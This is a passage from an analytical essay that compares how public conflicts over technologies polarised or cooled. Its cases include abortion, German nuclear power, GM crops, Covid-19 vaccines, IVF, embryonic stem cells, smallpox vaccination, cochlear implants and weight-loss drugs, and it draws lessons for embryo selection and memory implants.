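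Carmines and Stimson thought that few issues transform the parties. As Adams explains their theory, an issue can do so only if it cuts across existing party lines, stays prominent for an unusually long time and is "easy", meaning that people can form an opinion without technical knowledge. Whether parents should choose a child's intelligence is an easy issue, while the safety of an implant's electrodes is not.

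Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. Did political parties adopt opposing sides? If they did, their voters had a reason to sort.
2. Could objectors opt out? People who can avoid a technology have less need to stop others using it.
3. Were the beneficiaries visible? It is harder to oppose something that has plainly helped a neighbour.
4. Was a moral or religious identity at stake? If so, giving way could feel like betraying one's group.
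5. Was a compromise or substitute available? Either can let people stop fighting without admitting defeat.

### Abortion in the United States

In the summer of 1972, Gallup found that 68 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats thought the decision to have an abortion should be left to a woman and her physician. The following January, in *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right. Over about the next two decades, Democrats became more supportive of abortion rights than Republicans.

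Congress divided along party lines over abortion before the public did. Adams examined 176 votes on abortion in the House and Senate from 1973 to 1994. Until 1979, Senate Republicans divided over abortion in roughly the same proportions as House Democrats. By 1994, Democrats cast over 80 percent of their votes for the pro-choice side and Republicans cast about the same share against it, a gap of 65 points between the parties.

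Republican voters were on average slightly more pro-choice than Democratic voters until the late 1980s. Among the quarter of Americans most opposed to abortion, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by 35 percentage points in 1972, but by 1992 Republicans outnumbered Democrats by 18 points. The public's overall opinion of abortion hardly changed in those twenty years.

The parties continued to sort on abortion long afterwards. *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal* (Hartig, Cerda and Kallo, 2026) reports that in both 1995 and 2026, 60 percent of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. But the gap between the parties grew from 24 points in 2007 to 48 in 2026, almost entirely because Democratic support rose from 63 to 84 percent. Republican support slipped from 39 to 36 percent.

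Assuming the parties are equal in size, those figures give a correlation between party and opinion of 0.24 in 2007 and 0.49 in 2026. So 34 years after *Roe*, views of abortion were about as closely tied to party as views of AI's risks were in September 2026. The correlation doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and by 2007 some people had been basing their votes on abortion for decades, which voters have barely begun to do with AI.

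Americans are more divided over abortion labels than over abortion policies. *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, by Hogenboom-Jones, describes a 2026 Gallup poll in which 81 percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans called themselves pro-choice. Yet Hartig and colleagues found that a third of Americans felt that two statements the camps treat as opposites both described their views at least somewhat well: that the decision to have an abortion should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights.

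#### Who started it

Many people blame the Supreme Court for hardening the conflict over abortion. In one version of this view, from History News Network's *Overturning Roe v. Wade Could Remake American Politics*, state abortion reforms had provoked only sporadic protests until Roe made abortion a national issue and set off a conservative revolt.

*Before (and After) Roe v. Wade* (Greenhouse and Siegel, 2011) puts more weight on party strategy. The Catholic Church was already fighting state reforms before 1973, and Richard Nixon's strategists saw abortion as a way to win Catholic Democrats in the 1972 election. They attacked Nixon's opponent, George McGovern, as the candidate of "Acid, Amnesty and Abortion". Nixon privately thought abortion was not the federal government's business, and he told his aides to keep out of the *Roe* case. Republican strategists returned to the subject only in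 the late 1970s. *Conservative Digest*, a magazine founded by one of them, mentioned abortion three times in its first eight months in 1975 and in almost every issue in 1979.

The long delay counts against the simplest version of the court theory, that the ruling was enough on its own. Congress stayed muddled for six years afterward, and voters for about fifteen. The Southern Baptist Convention, now firmly opposed to abortion, still described its position as a middle ground in 1974. But the ruling may well have been necessary, because it gave opponents throughout the country the same target.

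A third explanation starts with voters. O'Brian (2019) found in *Before Reagan* that by 1970 people who opposed abortion also tended to hold conservative views on civil rights, feminism and the Vietnam War. Racial conservatives and supporters of the war were already joining the Republicans, so the party had an incentive to oppose abortion once the issue became prominent. Many conservative Democrats were then voting for Republican presidents while still calling themselves Democrats, which may explain the apparent conflict with Adams's finding about Republican voters.

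If O'Brian is right, a party's choice of side is less arbitrary than Macy's online experiments suggest, because it depends partly on what else a technology's opponents believe and which party they are already drifting towards. In the United States, this would make the Republicans more likely than the Democrats to oppose embryo selection, because religious conservatives are already in the party.

Parties can also shift faster when sitting politicians change their positions than when new members simply replace old ones, which is how Adams thought Congress mostly changed. In California's State Assembly, according to *From Personal to Partisan*, legislators at first split more by religious denomination than by party, and some incumbents later changed their votes to match their party's new coalition.

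#### Violence

The National Abortion Federation, which represents abortion providers, dates the first arson at a clinic to 1976 and the first series of bombings to 1978. An anti-abortion activist committed the first murder of a provider in 1993, in Florida. Attackers have killed eleven people, seven of them between 1993 and 1998 and the last three in 2015. The federation's *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* counts 42 bombings and 203 arsons from 1977 to 2024.

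These totals probably include some attacks that had nothing to do with abortion. One of the listed fires, in California in 1986, was started to cover up a burglary, and another led to a guilty plea for insurance fraud. But most of the murders were clearly connected to abortion, and several of the killers had supporters who called the killings justified.

In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to block or threaten people entering a clinic, and blockades became much rarer. In 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under that law. According to the federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report*, death threats and threats of harm rose from 38 in 2024 to 81 in 2025, and arsons from none to four. Recorded harassment rose from 1,899 incidents to 69,740, though 65,235 of the 2025 incidents were messages from a single campaign against a Colorado clinic's sex education camp.

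The dispute over abortion has reached all four levels of division, but not in order. Organised conflict came before *Roe*, and serious violence began long before voters had sorted by party. The dispute probably persists mainly because opting out does not satisfy opponents. An opponent can easily avoid having an abortion herself, but that does not resolve her objection if she believes that someone else's abortion kills a person.

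The beneficiaries are also hard to see, since many women never tell their neighbours they have had an abortion. A compromise that allowed early abortions and restricted later ones would suit many voters, but activists on both sides see it as giving up a basic right. As of March 2026, thirteen states, home to 23 percent of Americans, banned nearly all abortions.

### Nuclear power in West Germany

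Many of the people who began the German conflict were conservatives who feared for their vineyards, as the historian Stephen Milder describes on the Environment & Society Portal. On 18 February 1975, some 300 people, mostly middle-aged farmers and vintners, walked on to a building site near the village of Wyhl and stopped work on a reactor, which was never built. They had spent years building alliances with scientists in Freiburg and with protesters across the Rhine in France.

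In *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics*, Milder argues that the coalition grew because high-handed officials led local people to see the reactor as a question of democracy. The plant could then matter to people whose own livelihoods it didn't threaten, such as a student in Hamburg, as well as to the local winegrowers.

Later protests were much rougher. About 30,000 people gathered in 1976 at Brokdorf, in northern Germany, where police and protesters had already clashed. Work on the reactor stopped the following year. According to *The fall of German nuclear power* (Mecklin, 2013), 100,000 protesters faced more than 10,000 police when work was due to restart in 1981.

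The Greens became a national party in 1980 and entered parliament in 1983. The Social Democrats had overseen much of the reactor programme while in government, but in 1986 they voted to abandon nuclear power within ten years. That vote put the main parties on opposite sides about eleven years after Wyhl.

#### The same accident in four countries

Western European countries reacted differently to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted anti-nuclear protests reported in newspapers from Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Protests surged in Germany, and participation rose moderately in Switzerland. France had a few more protests but no significant rise in participation, and the Dutch hardly reacted. In the German town of Kehl, the authorities told children not to play on the grass,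 while across the Rhine French officials said the local lettuces were harmless.

Koopmans and Duyvendak think politics explains these differences better than radiation does. German campaigners were already fighting a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before the accident. They also had allies in parliament. In France, every major party supported nuclear power. The Dutch government, which faced an election within weeks, postponed its decision on new reactors, leaving protesters little to oppose.

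Radiation may still have mattered somewhat, because average exposure over the following year was higher in Germany than in France or the Netherlands. But nobody could have known this in the first weeks, when much of the protest began. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb also gives politics a large role. He found that across 18 wealthy countries before Chernobyl, a movement's effect on nuclear programmes depended on public opinion, divisions among leaders, political institutions and whether its goal was achievable.

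#### How it ended

Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a nuclear phase-out with the power companies in 2000. Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 but reversed this after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. A new law closed eight of the country's 17 reactors that year and set a 2022 deadline for the rest. By then the parties, once divided over nuclear power, had largely converged. OSW, a Polish research institute, reports that the law passed with votes from all parties, and Schreurs (2012), in *The politics of phase-out*, described support across the political spectrum.

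Germany's last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. By then two-thirds of Germans opposed closing them, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *End of nuclear era in Germany* (2023). The anti-nuclear movement had secured a phase-out law while it was popular, and the law remained in force after that support faded. A ban on embryo selection could also outlast its public support.

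The argument has since revived. In March 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors, as the Taiwanese news agency CNA (2026) reported, and members of the anti-nuclear generation objected strongly. In December, Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treated Germany as the main uncertainty.

Nuclear power caused disagreement, sorting and organised conflict in West Germany. There is less evidence for the third level, hostility towards ordinary people on the other side, though the broadcaster DW wrote that few disputes had polarised people there for so many decades. People living near a reactor could not opt out, and the benefits were invisible because nuclear electricity works like any other kind. But the conflict could end because Germany had substitutes in coal and wind power, whereas no substitute for abortion satisfies both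 sides.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and modified varieties now make up more than 90% of both crops. European shoppers were not hostile at first. In February 1996, two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well.

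In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after years of assurances that it was safe. That autumn, American soybeans arrived in Europe with genetically modified and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers who didn't want GM food could no longer easily avoid it. The main benefit of the new beans, easier weed control, went to American farmers.

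European opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops grew quickly. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004, and by 1999 British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. That year the French farmer José Bové helped destroy experimental rice plants in Montpellier, and 28 Greenpeace activists attacked a field of GM maize in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted the activists of criminal damage. By 2010, Europeans who opposed GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

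Europe's conflict over GM crops was organised, but it did little to sort voters by party, and there are few signs that Europeans disliked people who disagreed with them about the crops. Green parties led the opposition, but many on the right opposed GM crops too. A conservative minister banned the cultivation of GM maize in Germany in 2009, and Viktor Orbán's government wrote opposition to GM agriculture into Hungary's constitution in 2011. When the EU let its members choose in 2015, 17 countries and four regions refused to grow the crops.

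Americans' disagreement about GM food did not follow party lines either. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. Campaigners put compulsory labelling on the ballot in several states and lost narrowly in some, including Oregon in 2014, where the margin was fewer than a thousand votes. Congress passed a weak national labelling law in 2016, with support from both parties. Anyone who still wanted to avoid GM food could buy organic products, which exclude it.

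Researchers disagree about why Europe was so much more hostile. One common explanation is that the beef scandal destroyed trust in food regulators just as the crops arrived. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested in 2004 that industry also mattered, because European firms sold pesticides that the new crops would partly replace and so had less reason to defend the crops. EU rules also let a group of reluctant governments hold up approvals. These explanations are compatible, and the scandal alone would not explain why resistance lasted long after trust had partly recovered.

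Visible benefits seem to have mattered a great deal to public acceptance. Diabetics in Europe and America have injected insulin made by genetically modified bacteria since 1982, with hardly any protest. The patients were easy to identify and obviously better off. A memory implant for a woman with dementia would have a similarly visible benefit, but a slight gain in a child's expected intelligence from selecting embryos by score would be much harder to see.

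Ordinary soybeans were also a cheap substitute, so European shoppers gave up very little by refusing modified ones. In December 2025, nearly thirty years after the first shipments, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the strictest rules. Some opponents may have softened, but the agreement was probably also easier to reach because the exemption covers plants whose changes could have arisen through conventional breeding.

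### Covid-19 vaccines

Americans divided over Covid-19 vaccines in months rather than decades. The first three rows of the table show the share who told Pew they would get vaccinated or, in 2021, already had been. The last row, from the health research organisation KFF, shows the share who had received at least one dose.

| Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 79% | 65% | 14 |
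| September 2020 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| February 2021 | 83% | 56% | 27 |
| September 2021 | 90% | 58% | 32 |

During the 2020 election campaign, willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19 fell by 21 points in both parties. By February 2021, after Joe Biden won, Democrats were more willing than they had been in May 2020, while Republicans had regained only 12 of the 21 points. A similar split appeared slightly later in vaccination records. KFF's county analysis found that in late April 2021, vaccination rates were about 2 points higher in counties that had voted for Biden than in those that had voted for Trump. By early July, the gap was about 12 points.

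A party can evidently take a side against the advice of its most popular leader. Many Republicans resisted the COVID-19 vaccines even though Trump recommended them and his administration had paid for much of their development. When he recommended them at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed. Republicans had seen the virus as less of a threat since the spring of 2020, which gave them less reason to want a vaccine, and many distrusted the officials promoting it. Conservative broadcasters and state politicians may have had more influence than Trump because they repeated their doubts daily.

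#### What mandates did

Mandates persuaded some people to get vaccinated and angered others. Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) studied rules in Canada, France, Italy and Germany that required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. Weekly first doses in Canada rose by more than 60 percent after provinces announced the rules. The researchers estimated that by the end of October 2021 the rules had raised vaccination rates by about 5 percentage points in Germany, 8 in France and 12 in Italy.

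But compulsion also created opponents. Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles surveyed the same Germans about vaccination three times. Only 3.3 percent opposed getting vaccinated voluntarily in all three surveys, while 16.5 percent opposed it in all three if the government enforced it. About four in five of those who consistently opposed enforced vaccination therefore did not consistently oppose getting vaccinated voluntarily.

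In the United States, Stephen Rains and Adam Richards (2024) found that state mandates did not clearly raise Covid-19 vaccination. People in states with mandates were later less likely to get boosters and flu vaccines than people in states that had banned vaccine requirements. The states differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the sudden rise in Canada. Mandates may also work less well once people see a vaccine as a partisan symbol.

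Some of the resistance to vaccine mandates was bluster. In October 2021, 72 percent of unvaccinated American workers told KFF that they would quit if their employer required vaccination with no alternative, but only 5 percent of unvaccinated adults said they had left a job over a mandate. When the alternative was weekly testing, which was still inconvenient, the share who said they would quit fell by about half, to 37 percent.

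Mandates cannot have created the American party gap in vaccination, because most of it had opened before Biden announced a rule for large employers in September 2021. The gap between Biden and Trump counties grew by only one or two percentage points over the following months. The mandates mainly gave opponents something to organise against. Republican states passed laws forbidding them, and in January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the rule for large employers. Soon afterwards, Canadian truck drivers and their supporters, angered by a vaccination requirement at the border, occupied central Ottawa for about three weeks.

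#### Hostility between the vaccinated and unvaccinated

Covid-19 vaccines provide the clearest evidence that a technology can produce hostility of its own. Alexander Bor and colleagues described fictional people to 15,233 respondents in 21 countries, randomly varying vaccination status and other features, and asked how respondents would feel about such a person marrying into their family. Vaccinated respondents were as prejudiced against the unvaccinated as people commonly are against immigrants and minorities. Unvaccinated respondents showed little prejudice against the vaccinated, except for some dislike in Germany and the United States.

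The hostility therefore came mainly from users of the technology, who had some reason to believe that refusers were endangering other people and filling hospitals. The law student with a memory implant might look down on a classmate who declined one, but she would have no such complaint against him, because his choice would not make her ill.

Refusing vaccines could do great harm without closing the partisan gap. Jacob Wallace and colleagues found that, among registered voters in Ohio and Florida, excess deaths were 43 percent higher for Republicans than for Democrats after all adults could get the vaccine. These deaths were spread across many families, and people could rarely be certain that a vaccine would have saved a particular person, so the harm was easy to overlook.

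The division also spread to older vaccines. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who thought it extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children fell from 52 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2024, while Democrats' views changed little. In August 2025, a man who blamed the Covid-19 vaccine for his poor health fired at the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and killed a police officer.

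Covid-19 vaccines reached the first three levels within about a year of their release, and reached organised conflict at nearly the same time. This was mostly because Americans had been dividing over the pandemic since the spring of 2020, along the lines of two already hostile parties. Mandates then penalised people who opted out. The benefits were also hard to see, because people couldn't tell when a vaccine had kept them from being infected.

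### Which answers mattered most

| | Abortion (US) | Nuclear power (West Germany) | GM crops (Europe) | GM crops (US) | Covid-19 vaccines (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties on opposing sides? | Yes, from about 1980 | Yes, until 2011 | Mostly no | No | Yes |
| Could objectors opt out? | Yes, but it did not meet their objection | No | Hard at first | Yes | Not easily under mandates |
| Visible beneficiaries? | Rarely | No | No | Mainly farmers | Rarely |
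| Moral or religious identity? | Strong | Environmental and democratic | Some | Weak | Mostly political |
| Compromise or substitute? | Rejected by activists | Other energy sources | Ordinary crops | Organic food and labels | Testing, in some places |
| Levels reached | All four | Disagreement, sorting, conflict | Disagreement, conflict | Disagreement, mild conflict | All four |
| Time to party sorting | 15 to 20 years | About 11 years | Little after nearly 30 | None by 2016 | Under a year |

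The table has only five columns, while five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, so it can't show exactly how much each answer matters. Still, some explanations fit better than others. Religion is not necessary for a hard conflict, since the disputes over German reactors and European maize hardened without it. Parties are not necessary either, as the maize dispute shows, but both cases that reached all four levels had parties on opposing sides.

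Whether people organise against a technology seems to depend most on whether they can opt out of it. Conflict became serious where objectors could not avoid the technology or where avoiding it did not resolve their objection, and stayed mild where they could buy an alternative, such as organic food. This fits the 2025 experiment on enhancement, in which most people who would never adopt a technology did not want to ban it.

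By this standard, embryo selection has more potential for a hard conflict than the memory implant. Opponents who think embryos are persons can refuse to screen their own, but they will still object when other couples screen theirs. The beneficiaries are also hard to identify, because nobody can tell whether selection contributed to a clever child's intelligence. But the law could compromise by allowing screening for serious disease and forbidding it for intelligence, as Britain does.

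As long as healthy people can ignore the implant, it looks more like GM food in the United States. A requirement from an employer would make it more like a Covid-19 mandate, and would probably create opponents among people who had never objected to the implant itself.

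## Technology conflicts that cooled, and what cooled them

A conflict over a technology can end because opponents change their minds, win an exemption, lose, or stop paying attention. Polls taken decades later may look the same in each case, but the dispute is much more likely to return if opponents still hold their original objection.

### In vitro fertilisation

IVF is the usual example of public horror giving way to acceptance. A 1969 Harris poll found that most Americans thought it "against God's will", according to Reason, and Congress later considered outlawing it. Gallup polled the public in August 1978, less than two weeks after Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England. It found that 60 percent favoured IVF, 28 percent opposed it, and 53 percent said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*.

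The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that commentators use this story to predict that people will get used to designer babies, even though the public approved of IVF from the start. The objection has some force because nobody could have a baby by IVF in 1969, so Harris was measuring reactions to an idea. Gallup's question also favored IVF by pairing support with giving childless couples a baby and opposition with IVF being "not natural", so some of the apparent change in opinion may come from the wording.

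Most of the change in opinion about IVF had probably happened by the time it became common. In Australia, *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* found that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* argues that reactions grew more subdued as these treatments became commonplace. The Australian figures fit that account, but the nine-point rise over twenty years is small compared with the majority support IVF already had in 1981.

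#### Britain's 14-day limit

The harder argument in Britain was over research on embryos left over from IVF. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which took evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and received 695 submissions from the public. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) describes how the members gave up trying to settle whether an embryo was a person and instead looked for a rule that people who disagreed about this could accept.

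Warnock's committee considered ending embryo research on the fifth day after fertilisation, when implantation in the womb normally begins, or the eleventh, when it normally ends. Anne McLaren, a biologist on the committee, suggested the fourteenth. At about that point, the primitive streak, a forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, an American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979. Warnock wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, explaining that "everyone can count up to 14" (quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, 2026).

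The compromise did not calm people at first. Three committee members rejected embryo research altogether, as did most of the politicians who spoke in Parliament's first debates on the report in 1984. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned the research. According to The Spectator (1985), the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chances of becoming law.

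Powell's bill ran out of parliamentary time, and scientists organised to campaign for embryo research. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows how the campaign came to focus on preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), which tests IVF embryos for inherited disease. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when interviewers said it might help eliminate genetic diseases. A briefing that campaigners sent to every MP in 1988 had five lines on infertility treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap". Powell also divided his own side by saying he wanted to allow embryo testing, which some anti-abortion groups could not accept.

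On 23 April 1990, MPs rejected a ban on embryo research by 366 votes to 195 in a free vote, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. Five days earlier, doctors in London had announced the first pregnancies after preimplantation genetic diagnosis. Robert Winston, who led the team, thought this had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. Turnout also seems to have mattered, since votes for a ban had fallen by only 43 since 1985, while votes against had risen by 300. An election had changed some of the membership in between, but the scientists seem to have won mostly by bringing out MPs who had stayed away, and less by converting opponents. A voluntary licensing body had also been overseeing the research since 1985, according to the UK Parliament record of the debate.

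For many years the 14-day limit on embryo research barely restricted researchers, because they could keep embryos alive in the laboratory for only about a week. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 or 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, has recommended a longer limit. Cavaliere argues that the rule is valuable because it is a compromise, and that changing it whenever science advances would damage public trust. Legislators may likewise find it easiest to agree on a limit to enhancement before anyone can exceed it, but the agreement would be untested until someone could.

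#### The American dispute returns

Alabama's 2024 ruling that frozen embryos were children revived the dispute over IVF in the United States. That May, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 percent considered it wrong. But only 49 percent considered destroying frozen IVF embryos acceptable, while 43 percent considered it wrong. So at least 33 percent thought destroying the embryos was wrong but didn't say the same of IVF, even though clinics commonly discard embryos.

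Most Democrats and most Republicans accepted IVF, but they disagreed over legal protections for embryos, which 64 percent of Republicans favoured and 73 percent of Democrats opposed. That party gap is wider than most polls have found on AI.

Republican politicians have struggled to satisfy both groups of voters. In June 2026, delegates to the Texas Republican convention adopted a platform that called IVF destructive to fetal life and demanded regulation to prevent "eugenic practices". The party's Senate nominee, Ken Paxton, then said he strongly supported IVF (Birenbaum, 2026, *Paxton breaks with Texas GOP's anti-IVF platform*). Nine days later, he wanted to look into its "ethics and the morality" (Grinstein, 2026, *'We need to look more into' in vitro fertilization*).

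The uncertainty also affects patients. *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws' Unknowns* (Weinstock, 2026) describes a couple in California who had nine embryos stored in Michigan. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, they feared legal trouble if the embryos were damaged while crossing states that treated embryos as persons, so they asked the clinic to destroy them.

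IVF had become popular without resolving the objection to discarding embryos, and that objection mattered again once courts and legislatures could act on it. Embryo selection is especially vulnerable to the same objection because it involves choosing which embryos not to use. The Texas platform shows that some activists have already linked selection to the discarding of embryos.

### Embryonic stem cells in the United States

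In 1998 researchers in Wisconsin first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into almost any tissue. Extracting them destroyed the embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for this research to existing cell lines. Like Warnock's limit, the restriction gave each side something, but it immediately constrained scientists. The administration had spoken of more than sixty lines, but only about twenty proved usable.

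The parties took opposing sides on embryonic stem cell research, though Republicans were divided. Democrats campaigned for it in 2004, the year Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on it. Bush vetoed bills to loosen his limits on federal funding in 2006 and 2007, while Nancy Reagan and several Republican senators supported the research. Nobody had yet benefited from it. When the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, appeared in campaign advertisements in 2006, he represented patients who hoped for a treatment.

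In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his team and one in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. This let scientists do much of the same stem cell research without destroying embryos, and opponents of embryo research welcomed the discovery.

The timing only partly supports the idea that the substitute ended the dispute. Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits in 2009, opponents sued, and a judge briefly halted federal funding in 2010. The case lasted until 2013. Scientists also kept using embryonic cells. In a trial published in 2025, surgeons implanted nerve cells grown from them into the brains of twelve people with Parkinson's disease, and hardly anyone protested.

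That trial does not seem to have angered opponents, so the switch from embryonic to reprogrammed cells was probably not the only reason they had been quiet. Most had probably lost interest by then, and reprogrammed cells had given politicians a respectable reason to drop the subject. The dispute could still return. In January 2026 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, stopped paying for research on fetal tissue from abortions and said it would consider how to reduce reliance on embryonic stem cells.

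### Compulsory smallpox vaccination in England

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853. From 1867, magistrates could fine parents repeatedly for leaving the same child unvaccinated. Wealthy objectors could pay, but poorer ones sometimes lost their furniture or went to prison. Resistance was strongest in Leicester, where a demonstration in 1885 drew tens of thousands of people and most parents eventually stopped vaccinating. The town relied instead on isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts.

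A royal commission studied compulsory vaccination from 1889 to 1896. It concluded that vaccination worked but recommended ending repeated penalties for parents who refused. The Vaccination Act of 1898 then exempted parents who convinced magistrates that they sincerely believed vaccination would harm their child. Magistrates issued more than 200,000 certificates by the end of that year. Some magistrates turned applicants away, so the campaign against compulsion continued until 1907, when Parliament let parents claim the exemption by signing a declaration. The mass movement faded, although vaccination remained formally compulsory until the 1940s.

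The 1898 vaccination law is the clearest case of a right to refuse calming a conflict. It also fits German surveys on Covid-19 vaccines, in which many more people consistently opposed enforced vaccination than voluntary vaccination. But the law also changed the procedure. Doctors had often transferred material from one child's arm to another's, which parents feared could spread syphilis. Under the new law, public vaccinators had to offer to vaccinate at home with material from calves. Smallpox also became much rarer after an epidemic in 1901–02, so parents and officials had less to fight about.

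England's conscience exemption from vaccination harmed public health, because by the 1920s fewer than half of infants were being vaccinated. A conscience clause for a memory implant would not cause that kind of harm.

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the inner ear and stimulates the hearing nerve. It gives many deaf people useful, though not normal, hearing. Doctors regard this as treatment. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word, consider themselves a minority with its own language and culture, and do not think they need treatment. Their resistance is the closest precedent for a community defending itself against a technology that others say would improve its members.

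American regulators approved cochlear implants for children aged two and over in 1990. The following year the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision as scientifically, procedurally and ethically unsound. Activists also protested in France and elsewhere. Deaf adults could decline an implant, but parents chose for their children, and more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents. Each implant could mean one fewer person who grew up signing, so the right to refuse protected individuals but not the Deaf community.

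In 2000 the association took a much milder position. It accepted implants as one option among several and recognised parents' right to decide, while urging families to give deaf children access to sign language too.

Deaf organisations had some good reasons to reconsider their opposition to implants. The devices had improved, and some children with implants had grown up using both speech and sign, which showed that an implant need not cut a child off from other Deaf people. But the organisations had also failed to persuade hearing parents, who went on choosing implants. In Denmark, nearly all children born deaf now receive them. A group that kept condemning implants would have risked driving away its next generation. It is hard to say how much the organisations changed their position because they were persuaded and how much because they had lost.

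Some of the conflict moved to schools and clinics, where people still argue over whether children with implants should learn to sign. Gene therapy may also revive the conflict in a new form. Since 2024, doctors have reported using gene therapy to restore hearing in children with one inherited kind of deafness. The treatment leaves no visible device and could eventually make some kinds of deafness very rare.

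A preservation camp would start with almost the entire electorate unenhanced, an advantage Deaf signers never had as a small minority among hearing voters. But a church that condemned memory implants could face the same difficulty Deaf people did if its members' children began to get them, and it would have to choose between softening its teaching and losing those children.

### Weight-loss drugs

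IVF, stem cells, smallpox vaccination and cochlear implants became famous because people fought over them. Weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide, by contrast, have changed millions of bodies without dividing the public into camps. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. By November 2025, KFF found that 18 percent of American adults had taken a drug of this type, for weight loss or another condition such as diabetes, and 12 percent were taking one.

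People had plenty of reasons to fight over weight-loss drugs. Some activists objected that the drugs treated fat people as a problem to solve, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. criticised them before becoming health secretary. Users also face some disapproval. In a 2024 experiment, Sarah Post and Susan Persky found that people judged a woman more harshly if she had lost weight with one of these drugs than through diet and exercise. This is a small amount of the hostility that forms the third level of division.

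Neither party turned obesity drugs into a political cause. The Biden administration proposed in 2024 that public insurance cover them for obesity, and the Trump administration announced a deal with the manufacturers in 2025 to lower prices. Most of the public argument has been over cost and shortages, so people have been asking for more of the technology. The benefit is easy to see, anyone can decline the drugs, and users can stop taking them. Doctors had also prescribed the same type of drug for diabetes for years, so the obesity drugs arrived as a treatment, as the memory implant might.

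Adding one quiet case does not fully correct the bias from studying famous disputes, especially since it was chosen because it stayed quiet. A better test would take a random sample of technologies and count how many led to conflict, as McAdam did with energy projects. Most people also already approved of losing weight, whereas many object to raising a child's intelligence by selection.

### Separating the causes

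The best evidence that visible beneficiaries matter comes from comparing IVF with abortion. Both attract the objection that an embryo or fetus is a person, and people who believe this aren't satisfied by being free to opt out themselves. Yet only 10 percent of Americans call IVF wrong. IVF produces a baby whose parents badly wanted one, and other people can see that baby. The comparison is imperfect because abortion also involves disputes about sex and women's independence, and because it ends a pregnancy. A conflict can also cool without visible beneficiaries, as the one over smallpox vaccination did, even though nobody can identify a particular child who would have caught the disease without the vaccine.

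The effect of a trusted regulator is harder to assess. Britain has had one since the early 1990s and its dispute over IVF has stayed quiet, while the dispute returned in the United States, which has no equivalent. But the British are also less religious, and their parties usually let MPs vote freely on embryos and abortion, so Britain might have stayed calm with a weaker regulator. The clear limit did not settle the dispute by itself either, since MPs backed Powell's bill seven months after Warnock proposed the limit.

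The right to refuse probably did much to end the conflict over smallpox vaccination, though vaccination became safer and the disease declined at nearly the same time. That right did much less for Deaf organisations and, as with abortion, it cannot satisfy people who want to protect embryos.

Loss of interest is the hardest cause to isolate, since every cooled conflict eventually looks like one that people have forgotten. A rough test is whether people react when something reminds them of it. The Alabama ruling on frozen embryos brought protesters to the capitol within weeks, so people still cared about IVF. Almost nobody has protested trials using embryonic stem cells. But people may have stopped caring because there was a substitute for those cells, and one country's history isn't enough to separate the two causes.

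### Experiments on reducing hostility

Researchers have also tried to reduce hostility deliberately. Nearly all of this work concerns Democrats and Republicans, so it is only indirect evidence about hostility between people who use an implant and people who refuse one.

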